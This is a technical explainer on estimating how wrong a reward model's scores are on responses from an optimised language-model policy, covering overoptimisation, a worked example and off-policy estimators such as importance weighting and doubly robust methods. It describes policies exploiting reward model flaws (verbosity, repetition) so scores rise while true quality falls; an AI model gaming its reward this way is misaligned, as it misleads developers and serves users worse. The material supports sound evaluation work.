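# Estimating reward model error on the states a deployed policy will visit

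## What has to be estimated, and why does a held-out test miss it?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output in place of the human judgment or real-world outcome it predicts. Developers rely on reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model can take hundreds of thousands of scored responses. They train and test the reward model on responses from one system, then use it to change that system, which then produces different responses. The problem is to estimate how wrong the scores are on these new responses, and to identify what data could show this before release.

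Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation: estimating how one policy would do from data gathered under another. A policy is a system that chooses responses or actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the one whose responses people labelled to train and test the reward model. The optimised policy, which its developers mean to deploy, results from training or selecting against the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models, calling the prompt a state and the response an action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with a single step.

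### From comparisons to an optimised policy

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so most reward models learn from pairs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to a hidden reward r for each response y to a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

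Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one), where σ is the logistic function. This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

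The training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, so "score minus true reward" has no meaning until the two share a zero point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the zero point by shifting each reward model so that the starting policy's responses score zero on average. They also needed a true reward that they could compute for any response, so they used a large reward model, the gold reward model, in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Much of the later experimental work also uses a gold reward model.

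With a reward model in hand, the simplest way to optimise against it is best-of-N: draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's parameters to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The objective is

mean score under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting policy (normally the reference policy) and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over π's own responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier the response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. For best-of-N the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, so that picking from a thousand draws costs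 about 5.9 nats.

The exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, if one response scores 0.45 above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 90, whether the extra 0.45 reflects better quality or reward model error.

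### A small example

Suppose that responses to some prompt come in three kinds. Most are ordinary, a few are strong, and a very few are exploits, which are poor answers with some feature that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues mention repetition, verbosity and exaggerated style as such features.

| Response | True reward | Score | Score minus true reward | Share under reference policy | Share under optimised policy |
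|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 94.9% | 40% |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Exploit | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.1% | 40% |

The numbers come from no experiment, and the optimised policy is not the exact solution of the penalised objective. They keep the arithmetic easy.

The quantity to estimate is the mean reward error, which is the reward model's score minus the true reward, averaged over a given policy's responses. (Liu and colleagues define their error term with the opposite sign.) Under the reference policy it is 0.001 × 0.85 = 0.00085, and under the optimised policy it is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. From the reference policy to the optimised one, the mean score rises from 0.515 to 0.74, while the mean true reward falls from 0.515 to 0.40. A developer who watched only the score would report a gain from a training run that had made the system worse. This is overoptimisation,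 the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

Two other measures of error are common. Mean squared error averages the squared difference between the score and the true reward, so overrated and underrated responses cannot cancel out, as they can in the mean error. The share of pairs ranked wrongly counts only whether the order is wrong, not by how much. Benchmarks mostly report this measure, in the form of ranking accuracy, because it needs only preference labels and no numerical true reward, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

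| Measure | Reference policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward error | 0.00085 | 0.34 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0007 | 0.289 |
| Pairs ranked wrongly, among pairs of unequal quality | 2.1% | 75% |

Both columns describe the same reward model, which is 98% accurate on one policy's pairs and 25% accurate on the other's. A reward model's accuracy therefore has to be stated for a particular distribution over pairs of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) includes this distribution in its formal definition of accuracy. Of the three measures, the mean reward error is the most direct for judging the size of a deployment problem, since it is the amount by which the average score overstates what users get.

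The two policies are only 2.33 nats apart. By the formula above, best-of-27 produces about the same KL divergence, yet it would return an exploit less than 3% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

### Why the held-out test gives a different average

A held-out test set consists of labelled responses that the developers kept out of training. This guards against memorisation, but the responses still come from the reference policy.

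In the example, a test set of 1,000 reference responses contains no exploits with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and the measured error is then zero. With one exploit in the set the measured error is 0.00085, and with two it is 0.0017. All three results look negligible. A larger test set would not fix this, because it would still measure the average error on reference responses. With 100,000 responses, the set would contain about a hundred exploits and give a precise estimate of that average, 0.00085, but the deployed system's error is 0.34. The larger set would, however, contain enough exploits to examine, and an evaluator who knew that they were about to become 400 times as common could give them more weight, which is the idea behind importance weighting.

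Liu and colleagues point out that good prediction on the distribution of prompts and responses that generated the training data does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy induces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference the "reward-model generalization gap". The difference also affects training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the reference policy's pairs with the same loss averaged over the current policy's pairs. When no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, the setting that minimises the first loss generally does not minimise the second, even with unlimited data. In the paper's toy problem, an action is a point in a plane and the reward model is a tiny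 network. As the policy moves, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's own pairs decays quickly, and the true reward rises at first and then falls.

Whether real reward models behave this way is harder to say, because most studies instead ask whether reward models with higher held-out accuracy produce better policies. (Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* puts the usual ceiling on that accuracy at 60 to 75%.) Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped, used each in turn as the gold model for the rest, and compared accuracy with the true reward achieved by optimisation. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores and found correlations below 0.4,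 some of them negative. The two studies may well disagree because of their choice of models, since those of Wen and colleagues differ mainly in label noise, which accuracy reflects. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of its time, higher scores on the leading benchmark went with worse results after training. Scores on that benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), predict best-of-N results well, but success in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model. In both *RewardBench 2* and the study by Wen and colleagues, prediction is better for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, as one would expect if distance from the reference policy is the problem, since best-of-N only selects among the reference policy's own responses.

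These correlations are still indirect evidence, because a policy can perform poorly for reasons other than reward error. Razin and colleagues prove that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some language models to reason in writing before judging a pair of short stories, and others to judge without reasoning. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model at every size. Yet the judges without reasoning trained the better policies, by peak gold rating, in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the ranking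 on the fixed pairs did not hold once the pairs came from a policy that was changing during training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports reward models that were trained on other language models' responses and improved on their own validation data, but brought no improvement on the task they were meant for.

Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test set with responses from the model they were about to optimise. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose only slightly, to 0.65, for reinforcement learning. This result seems to contradict the preceding argument, but the new responses came from the starting policy, before any optimisation, so they are no better a guide to exploits than the old ones were.

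Error does not always grow, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is one of the few works to measure the target quantity itself, using an answer key to check the scores of all 25,600 responses that a small language model produced in each training run. Over 100 training steps, the mean score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the reward model slightly underrated the policy throughout. Shang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why errors may stay harmless. In a simplified model of training, wrong scores barely affect where the policy goes if they fall on responses that are improbable enough at the outset. However, the starting probability that their theorem allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the theorem may cover an exploit that begins at one in a thousand only if training is short. A tiny error on the reference policy does not show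 whether error will grow during training.

### New responses and new prompts

In the example, only the responses change, but deployment can change the prompts too. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) separate the two shifts in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a response shift, a different policy answers prompts from the same distribution. In their test case, a newer language model answers the prompts of a preference dataset. In a prompt shift, the prompts differ, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts is used to score summaries of news articles.

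An early comparison suggests that response shift reduces accuracy more than prompt shift does. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model for English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with no translation, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. The comparison covers only one reward model and a rather artificial shift. Translation also changes responses in ways unrelated to their score, whereas optimisation moves them towards whatever scores highly, so the drop of about seven points is weak evidence of how bad a response shift can get.

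Optimisation causes response shift, and the developer who ran it has the policies from before and after, so they can compute how much likelier each response has become. Prompt shift comes from users and circumstances, and nobody has a formula for the probability of next month's requests.

### What the evaluator can run and label

The choice of method depends on access, and three situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

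Sometimes the evaluator has only old logs of prompts, the reference policy's responses and their labels. The evaluator may be an outside auditor, or a developer who wants an estimate before paying for new data. If the logs include each response's probability under the reference policy, and the evaluator can compute its probability under the optimised policy, they can reweight the logged responses. Preference data pooled from several unknown sources often lacks the reference policy's probabilities.

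More commonly for chatbots, the developer can run the new policy at will but must pay for each label. Ackermann and colleagues describe fresh human comparisons as costly and time-consuming. The developer can still generate and score thousands of new responses, which gives the mean score of 0.74 at almost no cost and leaves only the mean true reward to estimate. Labeling fresh responses also catches more errors, since a hundred of them would include about 40 exploits, while a thousand old ones would include about one. Where an answer key exists, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, labels cost next to nothing and the developer can measure the error directly.

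In the third situation, the developer cannot yet run the new policy where it will be deployed. A software agent may act on live accounts, where a trial run could do harm, or the system may not have its intended users yet. The developer can still collect and label responses in a test environment, but those labels cover only that environment's prompts and states. If exploits make up 40% of responses there, they might make up 10% or 70% in use, and more labels from the same environment would not determine which.

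## How can labels on old responses be used to judge a new policy?

Suppose an evaluator has only 1,000 old labelled responses from the reference policy, along with the probability of each under the reference and optimised policies. The evaluator can use these probabilities to weight the responses, correcting for the difference between the log's mix of responses and the optimised policy's.

### Weighting each label by its density ratio

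Write e(x, y) for the score minus the true reward of response y to prompt x, and w(x, y) for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Importance weighting multiplies each labelled error by its density ratio and averages the products:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) · e(xᵢ, yᵢ).

In the running example, the density ratio is 0.42 for an ordinary response, 4 for a strong one and 400 for an exploit. Ordinary and strong responses have no error, so they contribute nothing to the estimate. Each exploit contributes 400 × 0.85 / 1,000 = 0.34, so a log with k exploits gives an estimate of 0.34k.

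To see why this is right on average, fix a prompt and write out the expected value of a single term when y comes from the reference policy:

Σ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · e(x, y) = Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y).

The reference probability cancels and leaves the mean error under the optimised policy. The result still holds after averaging over prompts if both policies answer prompts from the same distribution. The derivation also assumes that a response's true reward does not depend on which policy wrote it.

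The cancellation needs π_ref(y|x) to be above zero. If the reference policy never produces some response, the left-hand sum has no term for it, and the right-hand sum loses it too. The proof therefore needs the support condition, which is that the reference policy can produce every response the optimised policy can. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that when this condition fails, the estimate falls short by exactly the amount that the unsupported responses contribute to the new policy's average. If the reference policy never wrote exploits, the estimate in the example would be 0 instead of 0.34, however many of its responses were labelled.

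With support in place, the estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average over many logs, but an evaluator has only one. A log of 1,000 labels contains no exploits with probability 37%, one with probability 37%, two with probability 18%, and three or more with probability 8%. The corresponding estimates are 0, 0.34, 0.68, and at least 1.02, the last of which is more than the error on any single response. When the log contains no exploits, every weighted error is zero, so the standard error computed from the log is also zero and gives the evaluator no sign that the estimate could be wrong.

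The variance of the estimate is (1/n) times [the reference policy's average of w²e², minus the squared mean error]. The standard deviation here is 0.34, as large as the quantity being estimated, and noise in the labels increases it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, split the variance into parts from noisy rewards, differences between prompts, and differences between responses to the same prompt. The noisy-reward part contains the squared weights, whose average under the reference policy is the coverage coefficient. This coefficient is also the average density ratio under the optimised policy, and equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the example the coefficient is 161, and exploits account for 160 of that. If the random noise in each label had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would contribute a standard deviation of 0.006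 to an ordinary average of 1,000 labels and 0.08 to the weighted average.

### Support without accuracy

When the policies are language models, the evaluator can compute the density ratio without generating new text. The evaluator runs the response through both models, adds up the log probabilities of its tokens under each, and takes the exponential of the difference. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe this procedure in *Causal Judge Evaluation* and warn that the probabilities can be unreliable. Even for a policy meant to clone the logging policy, they found that the weights were far from equal.

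Language models also meet the support condition almost automatically. At each step, a softmax function turns the model's raw outputs into token probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to one. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every response, since its probability is a product of token probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues rely on this to justify their weights. The argument assumes that the system samples from the full softmax distribution, but many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some responses a probability of exactly zero.

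Support is a very weak condition, since it requires only that a probability be above zero. If the reference policy in the example instead wrote an exploit once in a billion responses, the density ratio would be 400 million. With 1,000 labels, the estimate would be 0 in all but about one log in a million, and 340,000 in that one. The average over all possible logs would still be 0.34, so the estimator would be unbiased but useless. An accurate estimate requires overlap, meaning that the reference policy has a non-negligible probability of producing whatever the optimised policy does, and a softmax does not guarantee this.

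### Steadier weights

The density ratios average to one under the reference policy, but in a given log they may not. Self-normalised weighting divides by their actual sum instead of by n:

estimate = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The result is a true weighted average, so it always stays within the range of the observed errors. In the example, if a log contains k exploits and the usual numbers of ordinary and strong responses, the weights add up to about 600 + 400k and the estimate is 340k/(600 + 400k). One exploit still gives 0.34, but two give 0.49 instead of 0.68, and three give 0.57 instead of 1.02. The standard deviation of the estimate drops from 0.34 to about 0.21.

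*On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives the large-sample variance as (1/n) times the reference policy's average of w²(e − mean error)². An exploit's error of 0.85 is closer to the mean of 0.34 than to zero, which explains the improvement. The ratios also need to be right only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

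Self-normalising biases the estimate. Its average over logs is about 0.26, because logs with many exploits no longer make up for the logs with none. For any quantity between −1 and 1, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove in *Importance Sampling* that the bias is at most 12ρ/n and the mean squared error at most 4ρ/n, where ρ is the coverage coefficient. With ρ = 161 and n = 1,000, these bounds are 1.93 and 0.64, while the actual values are about 0.08 and 0.05. The bounds are too loose to be of much use here because they have to cover the worst case.

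Bias of this kind shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard deviation, so most people ignore it when they have one large log. Deligiannidis and colleagues stress that it matters when someone averages many small estimates, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. An evaluator who normalised separately within each prompt would have this problem. With a single label per prompt, each weight would be divided by itself, so the estimate would be the plain average over old responses, with no correction for the new policy.

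The average weight is also a useful check, and it needs no labels. In a log without exploits it is about 0.6 instead of 1, which suggests that the log is missing responses that make up 40% of the optimised policy's output. Sachdeva and colleagues use essentially this quantity to measure how much of a new policy lies outside the old one's support. The more common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted samples the log is equivalent to. It can mislead badly here. It is about 6 for a log with one exploit and about 370 for a log with none, so the log that gives the wrong answer looks much more reliable than the one that gives the right answer.

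If a few very large weights cause the trouble, an evaluator can cap them. Capping the weights at 100 in the example makes each exploit contribute 0.085, and the standard deviation and average estimate are also 0.085. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) uses an equivalent method, a floor on the reference probability in the denominator, and the estimate is unbiased only if the floor is zero. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies a floor on the sum of the weights in the self-normalised formula, which stops the estimate from jumping when that sum is small.

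If c is the weight used divided by the correct weight, the bias from clipping is minus the optimised policy's average of (1 − c)·e. This is a special case of a formula from Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. An exploit has c = 100/400, so clipping removes three quarters of its contribution and the bias is −0.255. The clipped estimate still has a lower mean squared error than plain weighting, and a cap of 200 would lower it further. But clipping could make a safety check too reassuring, because it most reduces the weights of responses that have become much more common. If the reward model overrates those responses, the estimate will understate the error.

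Ackermann and colleagues, who use weights to retrain a reward model, needed much stronger measures. They raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 400 into 1.006 and e¹⁰⁰ into 1.1. They also replaced the reference probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% reference policy and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10. In the example, that mixture alone would reduce the average estimate to 0.008. Weights this close to 1 may well help training, but they remove almost all of the correction that an unbiased estimate requires.

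### Modelling the error

Another approach, the direct method, does not use the weights. The evaluator fits a model ê(x, y) to the old labels to predict the reward error, then draws unlabelled responses from the optimised policy and averages the model's predictions over them. Most developers can easily generate many new responses, so the variance from sampling can be very small.

The accuracy of the direct estimate depends on ê, the fitted model of the error. Suppose that an earlier batch of labels included a few exploits and that ê predicts an error of 0.6 for them, where the truth is 0.85. The direct estimate is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the batch had contained no exploits, ê would probably predict an error near zero for them, and the estimate would also be near zero. Dudík and colleagues observe that people usually fit such a model without regard to the new policy, so it may be accurate on responses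 that the new policy rarely produces. The bias of the direct method is the average error of ê under the optimised policy. Estimating that bias is the original problem again, with ê in place of the reward model. Using the reward model itself to predict the true reward is the extreme case, since the estimated error is then zero by construction.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the old labels to correct it:

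estimate = [average of ê over the optimised policy] + (1/n) Σ wᵢ · (eᵢ − ê(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

The weights now multiply only what the model got wrong. In the example, each exploit in the log adds 400 × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.1, so the estimate with k exploits is 0.24 + 0.1k. Its average is 0.34 and its standard deviation is 0.1, less than a third of the standard deviation under plain weighting. If the log contains no exploits, the estimate is still 0.24.

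The doubly robust estimator's bias is minus the optimised policy's average of (1 − c)(e − ê), with c defined as before. It is called doubly robust because the bias vanishes if either the weights or the model is right. When both are somewhat wrong, their errors multiply. For example, with the weights capped at 100 and the same fitted model, the bias is −0.075, compared with −0.255 for clipping alone and −0.10 for the direct method alone. The labels used for the correction should be separate from those used to fit ê, because a flexible model may reproduce its own training labels exactly, which would make the correction zero.

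Dudík and colleagues tested the three approaches on nine public classification datasets, treating the predicted class as the action and hiding the outcome of every class except one picked at random. The direct method had a large bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a lower error than plain weighting. These conditions were easy for weighting because the logging policy chose uniformly among at most 26 classes, so no density ratio could exceed 26.

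The evaluator could use weighting only to estimate the mean true reward, then subtract that from the optimised policy's known mean score. This is equivalent to the doubly robust estimator with a model that assigns every response a true reward of zero. In the example, the mean score is 0.74 and the weighted true reward is about 0.36 when the log contains no exploits, so the estimated error is 0.38. That is close to the truth because exploits are worth 0.1, which happens to be near zero. If the evaluator moves the zero point to the reference policy's average, as Gao and colleagues do, the same log gives an estimated error of 0.17. The estimate changes with this arbitrary choice of scale because it relies on an assumption about the missing responses, which cannot be checked from the log.

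### Weighting on a summary of the response

Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator are already the best possible in the worst case, up to constant factors, as Saito and Joachims note. Doing better requires some assumption about structure. Theirs is that a short description of an action captures what matters about it, in the way that a film's genre and director might predict whether someone will like it. In place of the ratio for the full response y, their estimator uses the ratio for its summary z:

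w(x, z) = P(z | x, optimised policy) / P(z | x, reference policy).

The running example already uses a summary in place of the full text, because "exploit" is a kind of response. Suppose that exploits come in two phrasings, equally common under the reference policy, and that the optimised policy uses the first 39.9% of the time and the second 0.1%. The ratios for the full texts are 798 and 2. With full-text weights, a logged exploit would count as 0.68 or 0.002, depending on its phrasing. Weighting on the kind of response uses the average ratio, 400, so either phrasing counts as 0.34. In general, the summary's ratio is the average of the full-text ratios among reference responses that share the summary. Averaging removes variation, so the variance is never higher than with full-text weights when the estimator's assumptions hold.

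The estimator is unbiased under two conditions. First, the reference policy must be able to produce every summary that the optimised policy produces, which is much easier to satisfy than the same requirement for every full response. Second, the summary must include everything about the response that affects the outcome, so that two responses with the same summary have the same expected error. Saito and Joachims call this second condition "no direct effect".

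A poor summary can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the summary records only length, and that strong answers and exploits are both long. Long responses rise from 5.1% to 60%, a ratio of only 12, so the weights look harmless. But each logged exploit now counts as 12 responses instead of 400, and the estimate averages 0.01. The reward model's score can also be a poor summary, even though it needs no extra computation and only exploits score 0.95 in the example. In a real system, some excellent responses would score 0.95 too. Weighting on the score assumes that the mix of excellent responses and exploits at that score is the same under both policies, and optimisation could easily change it.

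According to *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023), which combines summary weights with a fitted model, the no-direct-effect condition usually fails in practice because a perfect summary is hard to find. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) explains that a very detailed summary behaves like the full text and brings back the extreme variance, while a coarse one adds bias.

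Saito and Joachims found that accepting some bias can reduce error. In a simulation with 20 yes-or-no features, the error was lowest when they withheld four, although all 20 affected the outcome. In another simulation, with 10,000 logged samples, the mean squared error of plain weighting was 1.4 times that of summary weighting with 10 possible actions and 12 times with 5,000. Results were more modest on real logs from a fashion website, where summary weighting beat plain weighting in about 80% of runs when a selection procedure chose the features. Without that procedure, the two methods did about equally well. The number of possible paragraphs is far larger than 5,000, and nobody has a list of features that is known to capture everything a reward model can get wrong.

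The table compares the estimators on the running example, where the correct answer is 0.34. The direct and doubly robust rows use the fitted model that predicts 0.6 for exploits.

| Estimator | No exploits in log | One | Two | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Self-normalised | 0 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Weights capped at 100 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
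| Direct method | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | near 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Weighting on length | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the log has no exploits, only the two estimators with a fitted model give a nonzero estimate, and they can do so only because someone had already labelled exploits elsewhere. The worst estimate also has one of the smallest standard deviations, so a narrow error bar is poor evidence that an estimate is good.

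### When the labels are comparisons

From comparisons alone an evaluator cannot compute the mean reward error, but can estimate how often the reward model would rank the optimised policy's pairs wrongly. If a policy draws the two responses independently, the probability of the pair is the product of their probabilities. As Ackermann and colleagues show, the weight for a labelled pair is therefore a product of two density ratios:

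w(x, y₁, y₂) = [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] · [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is twice that between the policies. The coverage coefficient is an average of ratios, which multiplies across independent parts, so for a single prompt it is squared. Agapiou and colleagues show this multiplication for distributions with many independent coordinates. In the example, the KL divergence rises from 2.33 to 4.66 nats and the coverage coefficient from 161 to about 25,900.

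The effect on the estimate depends on which pairs the reward model gets wrong. Under the optimised policy, it misranks 48% of all pairs, or 75% of those where the two responses differ in quality. Pairs of an ordinary response and an exploit account for 32 of those 48 percentage points. A log of 1,000 pairs contains about two of them, each with a weight of 169. The other 16 points come from pairs of a strong response and an exploit, which have a weight of 1,600 and appear in about one log in ten. Most logs therefore miss those 16 points, but if a log contains one such pair, the estimated share of misranked pairs exceeds 160%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 56 percentage points, which is larger than the 48% being estimated.

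Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt these estimators to preference data. In their setting, a language model produces a ranked list of K responses and people rerank it. A policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the people's favourite. The obvious weight is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole ordered list. Bhargava and colleagues instead use the ratio for the unordered set, because people's preferences depend on which responses they see and not on the order in which the policy listed them. For each set, their estimator calculates the probability that the new policy would have put the favourite first, and averages these weighted probabilities in place of yes-or-no outcomes. This keeps the estimator unbiased and removes the variance caused by the random order. If people rank every candidate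 response, both policies produce the same set with certainty, so every weight is 1.

They also prove the corresponding results for a doubly robust version. They tested the estimators on 500 prompts with seven responses each, moving step by step from one small language model to another. Weighting on sets was the most accurate for lists of three or more. The direct method did well for pairs, but mainly because the right answer was close to 0.5 for most prompts, so a constant guess would also have done well.

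How much this helps with reward error is less clear. Whether a reward model misranks a pair also depends only on which two responses are in it, not on their order, so the same weights apply. But when the policy draws the two responses independently, both orders have the same density ratio, so ignoring the order does not reduce the weight. The method also rescales each policy's probabilities over a fixed list of candidates, seven in these experiments. This keeps the ratios manageable but leaves out any response that only the optimised policy would have written.

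## How many old labels are needed as the policy moves away?

An importance-weighted estimate from a single log is likely to be close only if the log is large enough, and the size needed depends on how far the optimised policy has moved. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient if the log density ratio is concentrated around its mean over the optimised policy's responses. That mean is the KL divergence, measured here in nats. If the log ratio typically differs from it by s nats, the required number is exp(KL) to within a factor of roughly exp(s).

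To see why fewer samples fail, suppose that nearly all of the optimised policy's responses have a density ratio close to exp(KL). The reference policy produces each of these responses about exp(KL) times less often, so their total probability under it is about exp(−KL). A log with far fewer than exp(KL) samples will probably contain none of them, and reweighting the other samples cannot make up for their absence. If the log has far more than exp(KL) samples, it will contain many of these responses, all with similar weights, so the weighted average will behave much like an ordinary one.

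The theorem also bounds the error. Write L for the KL divergence and suppose that the log has n = exp(L + t) labels. The average absolute error of the weighted estimate is then at most

‖e‖ · [exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)],

where ‖e‖ is the root-mean-square reward error, and both ‖e‖ and the probability P refer to the optimised policy's responses. The term exp(−t/4) is the sampling noise from responses whose density ratio is at most exp(L + t/2). The square root covers responses with larger ratios, which the log may have missed.

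At 10 nats the rule gives about 22,000 labels, and at 20 nats about 500 million. A large developer could pay people for 22,000 labels, but not for 500 million. Nor is 10 nats very far for a language model to move, because the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out. Over 500 tokens, 10 nats comes to 0.02 nats per token, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. (The same addition applies to a policy that acts over many steps.)

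### Why variance gives a larger number

The more familiar way to choose a sample size is to calculate the variance of the average weight, which is (C − 1)/n, where C is the coverage coefficient. For this variance to be small, n has to be much larger than C. C is never smaller than exp(KL), an inequality that *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses to compare the two. Both are averages of the density ratio over the optimised policy's responses, but C is the ordinary mean and exp(KL) is the geometric mean, and a few enormous ratios raise the ordinary mean much more.

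Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin flips. Suppose a response is 100 flips of a coin that is fair under the reference policy and lands heads 70% of the time under the optimised policy. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, while C is about 2.8 million. Most of C comes from sequences with around 84 heads, and the optimised policy produces that many heads only about once in a thousand responses. A log that misses those sequences can still give a good estimate of any bounded quantity. The 3,700 figure is rough, because the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, or a factor of about 50 in either direction, but even the top of that range is far below 2.8 million.

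For best-of-N, exp(KL) and C nearly agree because no density ratio can exceed N. With N = 1,000 and no tied scores, exp(KL) is about 370 and C is about 500. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) also found agreement in *Beyond exponential tilting*, which analyses methods for simulating rare events in systems with a little random noise. As the noise shrank, the variance and the KL divergence gave the same growth rates for the required sample size.

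When the coverage coefficient, C, and exp(KL) differ, the better guide to how many labels are needed depends on what the evaluator wants. C is better for guaranteeing a mean squared error, because that error includes the rare logs in which a huge weight ruins the estimate. In some problems, C is also the minimum log size needed. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) proves that if the density ratio itself, and not just its logarithm, stays fairly close to its mean, a log much smaller than C will very probably give a badly wrong estimate of some bounded quantity. Exp(KL) is the better guide to whether a typical log gives a close answer, and the only usable one when C is infinite. Sanz-Alonso prefers C whenever it is finite, but his argument covers quantities as extreme as the density ratio, whereas reward error is usually bounded.

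### When the error is concentrated on exploits

In the running example the KL divergence is 2.3 nats, so the rule suggests about 10 labels. A log of 10 reference responses contains an exploit 1% of the time, and in the other 99% the estimated reward error is zero.

The theorem's condition fails here, so the theorem is not at fault. The log density ratio is −0.9 for an ordinary response, 1.4 for a strong one and 6.0 for an exploit, and its standard deviation of 3.1 is larger than its mean. The error bound therefore stays above 0.68, twice the quantity being estimated, until there are about 15,600 logged labels. At that point exp(L + t/2) reaches the exploits' density ratio of 400, and the bound drops to 0.086.

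A separate theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis fits the problem better. It gives the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of an event under the new distribution with small relative error. This number is again an exponential of a KL divergence, but the divergence is computed after conditioning the new distribution on the event. Statisticians mostly use the theorem for events that are rare under the new distribution, but it also covers exploits, which are common under the optimised policy and rare in the log. The mean reward error in the example is 0.85 times the probability of an exploit, so estimating one is the same as estimating the other.

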